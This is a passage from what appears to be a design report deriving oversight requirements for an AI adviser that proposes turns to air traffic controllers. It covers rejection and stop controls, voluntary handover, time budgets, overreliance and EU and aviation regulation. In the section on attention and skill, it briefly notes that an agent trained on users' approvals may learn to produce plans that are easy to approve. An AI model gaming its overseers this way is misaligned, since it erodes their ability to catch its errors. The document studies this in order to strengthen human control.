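To be relevant, an answer has to address the comparison the controller has in mind. A controller who is considering a left turn doesn't need a list of everything that counted in favour of the right:

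- **F8.** When the controller asks why the adviser ranked one turn above another, the adviser shall display the factor that contributed most to the difference in their scores.

To be checkable, it should refer to things the controller can see. F2 already uses a highlight for aircraft the adviser hasn't checked, so the answer needs a different mark:

- **F9.** When a reason refers to an aircraft or storm cell, the adviser shall circle that aircraft or storm cell on the radar display.

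For faithfulness, engineers can use the removal test in 200 replayed conflicts. The 10 per cent threshold below is provisional, and an engineer should review cases where two factors could substitute for each other:

- **F10.** The adviser shall present a factor as a reason for a turn only if removing that factor from the calculation lowers the turn's score by at least 10 per cent.

If the team uses a language model, it also needs requirements for citations and contradictions:

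- **F11.** When a reason cites a written procedure, the adviser shall display the sentence that supports the reason.
- **F12.** If a distance in a reason differs from the distance on the display, then the adviser shall display "Figures disagree" beside the reason.

An answer that arrives late uses up time the controller needs to act on it. During a conflict it should also be short enough to read at a glance. "8 miles from the nearest aircraft; the left turn leaves 5" has 11 words and takes about three seconds to read. A quotation from a procedure will often be longer, so the limit applies only to the reason itself:

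- **F13.** When the controller asks for a reason, the adviser shall display the reason within one second.
- **F14.** The adviser shall limit each reason to 12 words.

Training is a better place for prompts to think first, because a delay there doesn't endanger anyone. Trainees can compare their choice with the adviser's and read a fuller explanation of the difference:

- **F15.** While training mode is on, the adviser shall hide its proposed turns until the trainee has entered a turn.

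To find out whether these answers prevent overreliance, the team needs to run the four-version experiment and then a test in which controllers have to ask for the answers themselves. If controllers don't reject more unsafe turns with the short answers than without any, the team should remove the answers from live use and keep them for training and reviews after a shift.

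## Requirements for operator control

The distances, highlights and reasons required so far are of little use to a controller who sees that a proposed turn is unsafe but can't reject it, or has no time left to find a better one. But adding controls does not always help, because each one takes effort to use and operators sometimes override good advice.

### Seven forms of control

Interdependence analysis calls the ability to direct the other party directability, and the law may require some of it. For the adviser, it can take at least seven forms:

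| Form | Example | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Dismiss the proposed right turn | A single action, with no need to give a reason |
| Edit | Change the turn from 20 degrees to 30 | New distances for the edited turn |
| Set constraints | Bar turns into the north-east corner | A list of active constraints, and a warning when no turn satisfies them |
| Ask for alternatives | Request turns for the southern aircraft | Options that really differ, checked against the same traffic |
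| Delegate a task | Have the adviser prepare the message that passes an aircraft to the next sector | A clear limit on the task, and a display of who has it |
| Take a task back | Finish the message personally | A record of what the adviser has already done |
| Stop | Switch the adviser off | A switch that works even if the adviser has failed |

Rejecting a suggested turn is the simplest control to build, but it can add work because the controller then has to find another turn. Setting a constraint takes effort at a quiet moment but may prevent several rejections later.

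### Degrees of automation

How much control an operator needs depends on how much the system does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. The adviser analyses traffic and proposes decisions, but the controller carries them out. The degree of automation would rise if the adviser showed one turn instead of three, and rise further if it sent the turn to the pilot unless the controller vetoed it.

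Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments on the effects of automation. As summarised in *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), they found that more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it lowers situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. They placed the main danger at the step from analysing information to selecting an action. The adviser takes that step when it ranks turns, but would not if it only drew the predicted gaps.

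The benefits appear in every shift and the harm only in rare failures, so a trial made up mostly of routine traffic will favour more automation. One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which changes who does what as conditions change. Johnson pooled 35 studies of it, published between 2000 and 2025, and gives approximate effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
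|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, not stated |

These averages are encouraging, but the adviser's team can't choose a design from them alone. Some of the studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others with no automation, so part of the benefit may come from having automation at all. The averages also combine systems that change the division of work themselves with systems that let the operator change it. Johnson reports the strongest gains from switching in response to the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent from switching in response to poor performance, perhaps because people dislike losing a task just after making a mistake. Higher trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable enough to justify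 it.

### The time budget

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition of meaningful human control that includes time: people must be able to make informed choices soon enough to affect the result. Suppose an aircraft climbs unexpectedly and creates a late conflict. Only 60 seconds remain in which a turn would still be useful, and the adviser's first-ranked turn is unsafe. The controller's steps might take these illustrative times:

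| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the proposed turn | 5 | 5 |
| Read the display | 15 | 20 |
| Decide against the turn and choose another | 20 | 40 |
| Radio the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it | 10 | 50 |

The controller has ten seconds to spare. An explanation that takes 15 seconds to read brings the total to 65 seconds, so the controller may understand why the turn is wrong but no longer be able to replace it. The short reasons in F13 and F14 take up to one second to appear and about three to read, which keeps the total at 54 seconds.

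But adding up averages is a poor way to check this budget. Suppose the four steps vary with standard deviations of 2, 5, 8 and 3 seconds, and the totals follow a bell curve. If the steps vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of √(4 + 25 + 64 + 9), or about 10 seconds. Around 16 per cent of overrides would then come too late, even though the average is 50 seconds. If controllers who are slow at one step are equally slow at the others, the standard deviation is 18 seconds and about 29 per cent would come too late. The steps can also overlap, since people begin to decide while reading. The averages may also come from different experiments with different people.

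The team should therefore measure a single interval, from when the adviser displays the turn to when the pilot has repeated the controller's instruction. The team should count every conflict in which the first-ranked turn is unsafe, because counting only rejected turns would miss cases where the controller runs out of time while reading.

- **P2.** In simulator test T2, with 60 seconds left for a useful turn, controllers shall issue a safe instruction in time in at least 70 per cent of the conflicts in which the adviser's first-ranked turn is unsafe.

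The threshold is provisional, and lower than P1's because there is less time. If controllers recognise 80 per cent of the unsafe turns and make 84 per cent of their overrides in time, they override only 67 per cent of unsafe turns in time. Cutting the average time to override by about two seconds would be enough to meet the threshold if the times for each step vary independently, but the cut would have to be about 11 seconds if slowness at one step goes with slowness at the rest. The team can find out which is the case only by measuring the whole interval. If no display lets controllers act fast enough, the adviser could stop ranking turns in late conflicts and show only the gaps.

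### Voluntary and forced handover

When a system can take over an operator's tasks, someone has to decide when it does so. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of deciding this with 24 US Army aviators. Each completed four ten-minute sessions in which they watched warning lights, followed radio instructions, tracked a target and managed fuel, all at once. The automation could do any of the tasks to a standard of about 80 per cent. It estimated workload from a computer model of the tasks, and when the estimate crossed a limit, it either suggested taking over a task (voluntary handover) or took it over (forced handover). In half the sessions, a transparent display showed the workload estimate and the limits. In the rest, the aviators saw only the automation's switches.

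| Average score (higher is better) | Voluntary, plain display | Voluntary, transparent | Forced, plain display | Forced, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Projection | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Radio task | 62 | 77 | 48 | 41 |

Comprehension was much better with voluntary handover than with forced handover, and results on the radio task were also better. Perception was slightly better with forced handover. Some of the gain in comprehension may simply be memory, because one question was about which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who approved each change.

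The aviators also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had handed it over voluntarily. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-placed trust. But the automation was only about 80 per cent reliable, so watching it less could equally mean missing more of its errors.

The conclusions about transparency are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues report that transparent displays increased workload and harmed multitasking and projection, and they recommend plain displays as the default. But their averages for multitasking efficiency and projection are higher with the transparent displays. The transparent panel also let aviators change how the automation made its decisions, so the comparison did not separate the effects of information from those of control. Until researchers resolve the contradiction, this study gives the adviser's team no reason to remove F1 or F2.

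Forced handover also prevented the aviators from refusing or reversing the change. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harm came from the system acting first or from the aviators being unable to undo its action. A system that acts first but allows a veto might do better, and an air traffic project has designed one.

### Handing tasks over and back in CODA

CODA is a European project developing an assistant for routine air traffic tasks, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's three modes. In Manual mode, the assistant only provides information. In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take a task and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the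 controller, who has a short time to veto it.

The assistant may take a task only if the task meets all five of these conditions:

- It does not create, change or replace a safety-critical clearance.
- It has no immediate effect on the separation between aircraft.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it and reverse it.
- Nothing in the current traffic or communications makes delegation ambiguous.

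Whether an action can be delegated to the AI aid depends on the situation. The aid may be allowed to change an aircraft's speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but speed changes that keep two aircraft apart stay with the controller.

To choose a mode, the assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), both now and in the near future. For each of them it calculates:

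score = w₁ × current rating + w₂ × predicted rating

The two weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. With equal weights, medium traffic that the system expects to become heavy scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If the prediction drops back to medium, the score falls to 2. With a single threshold of 2.4, the assistant would change mode every time the prediction wavered. CODA therefore uses a lower threshold for moving down than for moving up, and the score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time. If the thresholds are 2.4 and 1.6, a dip to 2 changes nothing. (The weights and thresholds here are illustrative.)

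Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, which may come from body sensors. If the estimate becomes unreliable, the assistant drops to a lower mode. This protects the controller's authority, but a loose sensor could bring back a stream of approval requests at the busiest moment of a shift. Veyrié and colleagues used workshops with controllers to shape the design, but they don't measure its effect on performance.

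The five conditions are still a useful check on which tasks the adviser might take over. Preparing a message to the next sector meets them in ordinary traffic. Watching whether an aircraft is turning as instructed does not, because a missed turn affects separation at once. The adviser gives no help with this task now, but it could warn that an aircraft isn't turning, as long as the controller goes on watching.

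The veto in Proactive-Strong is untested here, and voluntary handover has at least some evidence behind it, so the adviser should ask first:

- **F16.** When the adviser suggests taking over a routine task, the adviser shall leave the task with the controller until the controller approves.
- **F17.** When the controller takes back a task, the adviser shall stop work on the task within one second.
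- **F18.** When the controller takes back a task, the adviser shall display the steps it has completed.

A task is reversible only up to a certain point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, when their actions are irreversible. The adviser has a small version of the same problem, because nobody can unsend a message that the next sector has already acted on. The design should put the controller's decision before that point:

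- **F19.** The adviser shall hold each message it prepares until the controller sends it.
- **F20.** When the controller presses "Stop", the radar display shall remove the adviser's proposed turns within one second.

Like F4, F20 applies to the radar display in case the adviser has failed. Only another instruction, not the switch, can cancel a turn that the controller has already radioed.

### Overrides that make things worse

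People are more willing to use an imperfect aid if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018), participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. They chose the algorithm much more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Even a small permitted adjustment was enough to change their choice, and allowing larger ones made little difference.

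The benefit came from using a forecast that was better than the participants' own. Small adjustments to a forecast also tend to do little harm, whereas turning an aircraft five more degrees may put it in the path of another. The result supports letting controllers edit turns, but it does not show that the edited turns will be safe.

Harmful overrides can outnumber useful ones when an aid is usually right. If one first-ranked turn in 500 is unsafe, 10,000 conflicts at work will produce 20 unsafe first-ranked turns and 9,980 safe ones. Controllers who only just meet P1 reject 16 of the unsafe turns and 499 of the safe ones, so they have to find their own turn 515 times.

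| Unsafe share of controllers' own turns (illustrative) | Unsafe turns missed | Unsafe turns introduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 in 20 | 4 | 26 | 30 |

If controllers had accepted everything, 20 unsafe turns would have gone through. Their overrides therefore help in the first case and do harm in the second, and break even at about 3 unsafe turns per 100. P1 can't be used to distinguish between the two cases because it counts only rejections, not what the controller does next. The simulator must also record whether each replacement was safe.

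Making rejection harder would reduce harmful overrides, but it would reduce useful ones too. It is better to check the controller's turn as carefully as the adviser's:

- **F21.** When the controller enters or edits a turn, the adviser shall display the predicted closest distance with and without that turn within one second.

The check must not block the instruction. The adviser may be missing an aircraft or storm that the controller knows about, and in a late conflict the controller may have to speak to the pilot before reading the result.

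### An active role instead of approval

All these controls still leave the controller responding to what the adviser proposes. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) argues that this passive role is a cause of poor oversight. An explanation may help people understand a decision, but it still leaves them approving or rejecting the system's outputs. The paper proposes replacing one large AI with many small building blocks, each simple enough to understand. People would set the strategy and priorities and decide which blocks to use to carry out the work.

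To find suitable blocks, analysts break a job down into goals, tasks and subtasks. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they rate each candidate as low, medium or high on three criteria:

- **Clarity of purpose:** people can tell immediately what the block is for.
- **Process transparency:** people can follow the steps from input to result without knowing how the AI works inside.
- **Granularity:** the block is a complete action that people can combine with others, and is neither so large that it becomes obscure nor so small that there are too many to manage.

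In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate for a block because it hides several trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is a better one. For air traffic, one block might list every aircraft near a path, another might draw all the turns that keep at least seven miles of separation, and a third might sort those turns by delay. A controller would more easily notice an aircraft missing from the list than one left out of the calculations behind a finished ranking.

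Dettling and colleagues have proposed this method but have not yet built or tested a system based on it. Putting blocks together takes time, and in the 60-second conflict the controller had ten seconds to spare even with a finished proposal on the screen. Individually understandable blocks can also combine in ways that are hard to foresee.

Controllers can take part of this active role before the traffic builds up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting the conditions under which an AI agent may act in advance, including the level of uncertainty or other event that must bring a person back in. This adds to the power to intervene later and does not replace it. At the start of a shift, an air traffic controller could close an area where storms are forming and set a minimum gap of seven miles. The adviser would then need to meet two more requirements:

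- **F22.** While a constraint is active, the adviser shall propose only turns that satisfy the constraint.
- **F23.** If no turn satisfies the active constraints, then the adviser shall display the constraint that rules out the most turns.

Without F23, an empty list could mean that no safe turn exists or that the controller closed an area two hours ago and forgot about it. The adjustable target separation that MAHALO suggested, which is still untested, would be another such constraint. A controller who sets a wide separation may get long detours or no proposals at all.

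### Attention, motivation and skill

Even well-designed controls may fail if overseeing an AI makes people worse at oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is already happening with AI agents. An agent produces more steps than its user can review and keeps asking for permission, until the user approves requests without paying close attention. The user also gets less practice at the underlying task, and so becomes less able to spot mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

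Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they happen. An agent may also produce the right output for the wrong reason, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so its overseer must review the process as well as the result. The adviser is closer to the search engine, since it suggests turns and does nothing until the controller speaks. But controllers who accept nearly every turn could fall into the same habit of approval.

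The evidence for lost skill is weaker than the argument suggests. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, including one of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Johnson found that none of the 35 studies of adaptive automation had measured long-term skill. Two had tested people without the automation afterwards, and one of these found no significant difference while the other suggested a slight decline.

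There is better evidence about what oversight work feels like. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but the task was repetitive, and one tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

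In week 9, the researchers added new features and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. This was the only time the comments affected the assistant. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. Afterwards, all but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, the sense of understanding the work and doing it well. But the tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design alone can't remove that doubt.

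Eight tutors with no deadline in minutes are a long way from a control room. Controllers also see the effect of their instructions on the radar within a minute or two. What they can't see is the effect of rejecting a turn, and a controller who has to dismiss the same turn three times will reasonably conclude that there is none:

- **F24.** When the controller rejects a turn, the adviser shall withhold that turn for the rest of the conflict unless the controller asks for it.

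The requirements should cover operators' practice separately, because using the AI reduces it. A controller who handles 20 conflicts a shift and rejects 5 per cent of the proposed turns works out about one turn per shift instead of 20. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors in the AI's output to check whether people notice them. In air traffic control, errors should be planted only in a simulator. Even there, the employer should decide beforehand who may see the results, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance.

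None of these studies shows how much practice is enough, so the team specifies the skill that controllers must keep:

- **P3.** In simulator test T3, after six months of using the adviser, controllers working without it shall choose a safe turn in a share of conflicts no more than two percentage points below their share before its introduction.

The two tests must use equally difficult traffic, and the team must run the first before introducing the adviser, because it can't reconstruct that result later. Newly qualified controllers who have never worked without the adviser need a fixed standard instead, such as the average score of earlier trainees. If controllers fail P3, the employer can schedule more unaided sessions in the simulator or in light traffic. If that doesn't restore their skill, the team should reduce what the adviser does, for example by having it show the gaps and leave the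 choice of turn to the controller.

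## What laws and sector regulators require

Laws and regulators set requirements for decision aids that apply regardless of what a team's own evidence shows. Most are as general as a meta-requirement, so designers still have to work out what to display, how quickly to display it, and how well operators must perform.

### Which rules reach the adviser

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas'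 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The delay is partly because the supporting European standards are late. These standards are meant to give developers technical solutions for meeting the duties. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) links the new dates to their availability. Without the standards, developers have to design largely from the Act's general wording.

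The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to civil aviation indirectly, through aviation rules. Under the amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements "into account". Aviation authorities keep their own approval and enforcement systems. Aviation rule-makers seem to have more room to depart from the Act than machinery rule-makers, because new machinery rules must ensure that the requirements "are reflected".

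The adviser also has to count as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify. The adviser proposes turns to keep aircraft apart, so it should count. But the test depends on the purpose the provider declares, and a provider might describe the same software as a convenience for controllers, even though any unsafe turns it proposed would be just as dangerous.

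### Article 13: instructions for the employer

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the adviser, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the air traffic service. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, covers what the provider must tell the deployer.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, without defining "sufficiently". Paragraph 2 requires clear, complete instructions for use, and paragraph 3 lists their contents. The entries for the adviser are illustrative.

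| Clause | What the instructions must contain | For the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | The provider's identity and contact details | The software company's name and address |
| 3(b)(i) | Intended purpose | Proposing turns when two aircraft are in conflict |
| 3(b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | First-ranked turns are safe 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% near storms |
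| 3(b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | Controllers accepting turns unread in heavy traffic |
| 3(b)(iv) | Any capabilities for explaining the output | Reasons on request |
| 3(b)(v) | Performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate | Not relevant here, but a clinical aid might list groups of patients |
| 3(b)(vi) | Details of input or training data, when appropriate | Weather data no more than four minutes old |
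| 3(b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | Which aircraft the "closest distance" covers |
| 3(c) | Changes planned at the first official assessment | Yearly retraining on new traffic |
| 3(d) | Human oversight measures | How to reject, edit and stop |
| 3(e) | Computing needs, lifetime and maintenance | Server specification and update schedule |
| 3(f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | The record of accepted and rejected turns |

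Most of this information would be in a manual. The air traffic service would learn that the adviser is less reliable near storms, but Article 13, unlike F7, doesn't require a reminder on the radar display when a storm is near.

Clause 3(b)(iv) requires the provider to describe the system's capabilities for explanation "where applicable", but not to build any. A provider could leave out the "why" function and meet this clause, although the general duty in paragraph 1 would still apply.

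### Article 14: what the controller must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system. Under paragraph 1, they must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both, so training can count as an oversight measure. Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

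| Clause | The controller must be able to | The adviser's requirements | What the designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | F2, F4, F7 | Which limits matter during a conflict |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | None directly | Almost everything |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | F1, F3, F8 | How to tell whether an interpretation is correct |
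| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | F21, F24, P2 | How long an override may take |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | F17, F20 | What a safe state is |

The last clause is hard to meet because, although pressing "Stop" removes the proposed turns within a second, a controller with 20 aircraft on the display must then find every turn unaided. Halting the adviser is safe only if the controller can still do this, which P3 tests. Paragraph 5 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, so it doesn't apply to the adviser.

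The review by Saghafian and colleagues includes four questions that users should be able to ask: why the system did one thing instead of another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. These questions largely overlap with clauses 4(a) to 4(d), but are easier to design from because each needs a specific answer.

### Turning one clause into two requirements

Clause 4(b) leaves much for the designer to derive because it states only a goal. A simulator finding comes with an effect size, the conditions under which it was observed and a possible cause, but a team working from the clause has to find these itself.

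The most literal response would be a permanent label reading "You may rely on this adviser too much". This would arguably satisfy the wording, but the label would be the same for safe and unsafe turns. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, comparably general warnings did not improve accuracy.

The adviser could instead show controllers how often they accept its turns, but this would reveal very little about whether they check them. If one first-ranked turn in 500 is unsafe, a controller who rejects only the unsafe ones accepts 99.8 per cent, while one who never checks accepts 100 per cent. At 20 conflicts a shift, an unsafe turn appears about once in 25 shifts, and the controller may never learn that it was unsafe.

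Controllers can see their own mistakes more clearly in a simulator, where the instructor knows which turns are unsafe. The operator need is to know when and how they follow wrong advice, which leads to a feature requirement:

- **F25.** When a training session ends, the simulator shall replay each unsafe turn that the controller accepted.

To test F25, engineers could run 50 scripted sessions and check that the replay includes every accepted unsafe turn and no safe turns. Paragraph 3 allows the software company to supply the scenarios and the air traffic service to run the sessions.

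A questionnaire could establish whether controllers know about overreliance, but paragraph 2 makes reducing risk the purpose of oversight. The performance requirement should therefore measure what controllers do. It should also test them long after training, because the clause requires them to "remain" aware:

- **P4.** In simulator test T4, controllers who are due for their next training session shall reject at least 80 per cent of the adviser's unsafe first-ranked turns and no more than 5 per cent of its safe ones.

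The thresholds are the same as P1's. Suppose controllers reject 86 per cent of unsafe turns just after training, 82 per cent three months later and 71 per cent after six months. A six-month training interval would fail P4, while a three-month interval would pass if controllers also stayed within the limit for safe turns. Clause 4(b) sets no limit for safe turns because it mentions only overreliance. The Australian government's *Summary table requirements* covers overreliance, underreliance and aversion to AI together, but only as a recommendation. Its mandatory criteria include explaining an AI system's capabilities and limitations.

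Meeting F25 and P4 would not guarantee compliance. The 80 per cent figure comes from the operator model rather than the Act, and an authority could also expect a measure on the live display. The team should record clause 4(b) as the source of both requirements and revisit them when a relevant standard or aviation rule appears.

### Aviation: levels of AI and proposed rules

In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels, from 0 to 3, by its relationship to the person using it. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, published a fuller account in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), which splits Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B).

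| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Software that counts yesterday's flights |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The adviser proposing turns |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work and reports back | The adviser preparing a message to the next sector |
| 2B | Shares situation awareness with the person and can change who does what | An assistant that negotiates a new plan with a controller |
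| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software that keeps drones apart by itself |

The adviser would probably move from Level 1 to Level 2A once it took over routine tasks, so the team should classify the adviser's functions separately. Systems at the same level can also differ in what happens when the controller does not act. EUROCONTROL's examples of 2A include an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft use a runway and puts a new order into effect if the tower controller does nothing for a short time. The adviser, by contrast, holds each message until the controller sends it.

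EASA wants the level of explanation to suit the safety and operational context. It also wants a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The adviser's team can use P2 to answer that question for late conflicts, by measuring whether controllers can replace an unsafe turn within 60 seconds.

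The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September conference paper lists only the first. EASA expects the work to affect regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controller licensing, among others, so the second proposal may matter most for the adviser.

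EASA also publishes technical guidance in concept papers. The second, from 2024, covers explainability for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and has a separate chapter on human factors, according to its table of contents. The proposed third, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

### EUROCONTROL's 165 requirements

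The EUROCONTROL paper goes further than EASA's general themes and sets out 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They come from HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation. The work began with the kinds of AI likely to appear in cockpits and control rooms, then reviewed about 70 years of human factors research to find what existing requirements lacked. The set deliberately covers more than a regulator's would, including organisational practices, staff competence and well-being.

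One new area is operational explainability, which means explaining advice in terms that crews use in their work. One of the project's prototypes helps pilots choose another airport when bad weather closes their destination. It finds up to three options in less than a minute, whereas crews can take 12 to 15 minutes, and the pilots can question its choice. The time saved could be enough for the crew to check the options properly, if they use it for that.

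*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports applying the set of requirements to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower. Early results suggest that design teams find the set acceptable and that it works at different stages of design. These results support using it as a checklist for omissions, but they don't show that operators make better decisions with the resulting systems.

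The paper also claims that EU law currently rules out large language models in safety-critical systems. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 contains such a ban, and EASA listed language models as a discussion topic for its September 2026 AI conference. A team that wants a language model to write the adviser's reasons should check the current aviation rules.

### Medicine and nuclear power

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

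The test gives developers a strong reason to show their evidence, but it concerns what the software is intended to let users do. A clinician could still accept a recommendation without opening a good explanation of its basis, just as people in the student task often barely read the AI's advice. Under a stricter test in EASA's paper, AI tools that aviation organisations use may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A controller's glance at a proposed turn would hardly count as full verification, since even P1 allows one unsafe turn in five to get through.

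The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to requiring a performance test. Its human factors review model, NUREG-0711, covers a control room's development from analyzing operators' tasks to designing displays, procedures and training. It calls for validation in which crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator and the applicant compares their performance with set criteria. The NRC didn't write the model for AI. A capable crew can compensate for a poor aid, so a developer who added an AI aid would need scenarios in which the aid gives wrong advice.

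### What each regime makes a developer prove

| Regime | What the developer must show | What may remain unproven |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The design and instructions make effective oversight possible | Whether people reject wrong output |
| EASA's approach, with rules still in preparation | The system works within its limits and the human role is workable | What level of human performance is good enough |
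| FDA exemption | The software is intended to let clinicians review the basis for its advice | Whether clinicians do so |
| NRC review | Crews meet performance criteria in a simulator | How crews handle errors that the scenarios leave out |

Of the four, only the NRC review centres on operators' measured performance. An air traffic team isn't subject to it, but would benefit from working to the same standard. Results from P1, P2 and P4 would also help show that oversight is effective under Article 14 and that the controller's role is workable under EASA's approach. If the team relied only on a manual that met every clause of Article 13, it would lack these results and would have to recruit controllers to produce them after the design was finished, when changes cost most.

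## Measuring trust and reliance

Testing P1 and P4 requires a simulator and trained controllers, because the test has to measure whether controllers reject the unsafe turns. A trust questionnaire would cost less, and a log of accepted turns would be easier to collect, but neither measures this.

### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire has people rate how far they agree with statements about the aid, and the trust score is the average of their ratings. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements with a seven-point scale. One was "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Another was about whether the AI would keep the participant's best interests in mind, which makes little sense for software that ranks turns.

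People's ratings of their own trust and reliance predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed them. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to give lower ratings. A team that chose the display with the highest trust score might therefore choose one whose users are less likely to check the evidence.

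A trust score also can't be checked against a correct value. A more useful question for controllers would be, "Of the next 100 first-ranked turns near storms, how many do you expect to be safe?" If a controller answers 90 and the measured figure is 70, the controller overestimates the adviser by 20 points. The team should ask separately about clear weather. The answers show how well controllers' trust matches the adviser's capability, but not whether controllers act on that trust.

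### Agreement, switching and response time

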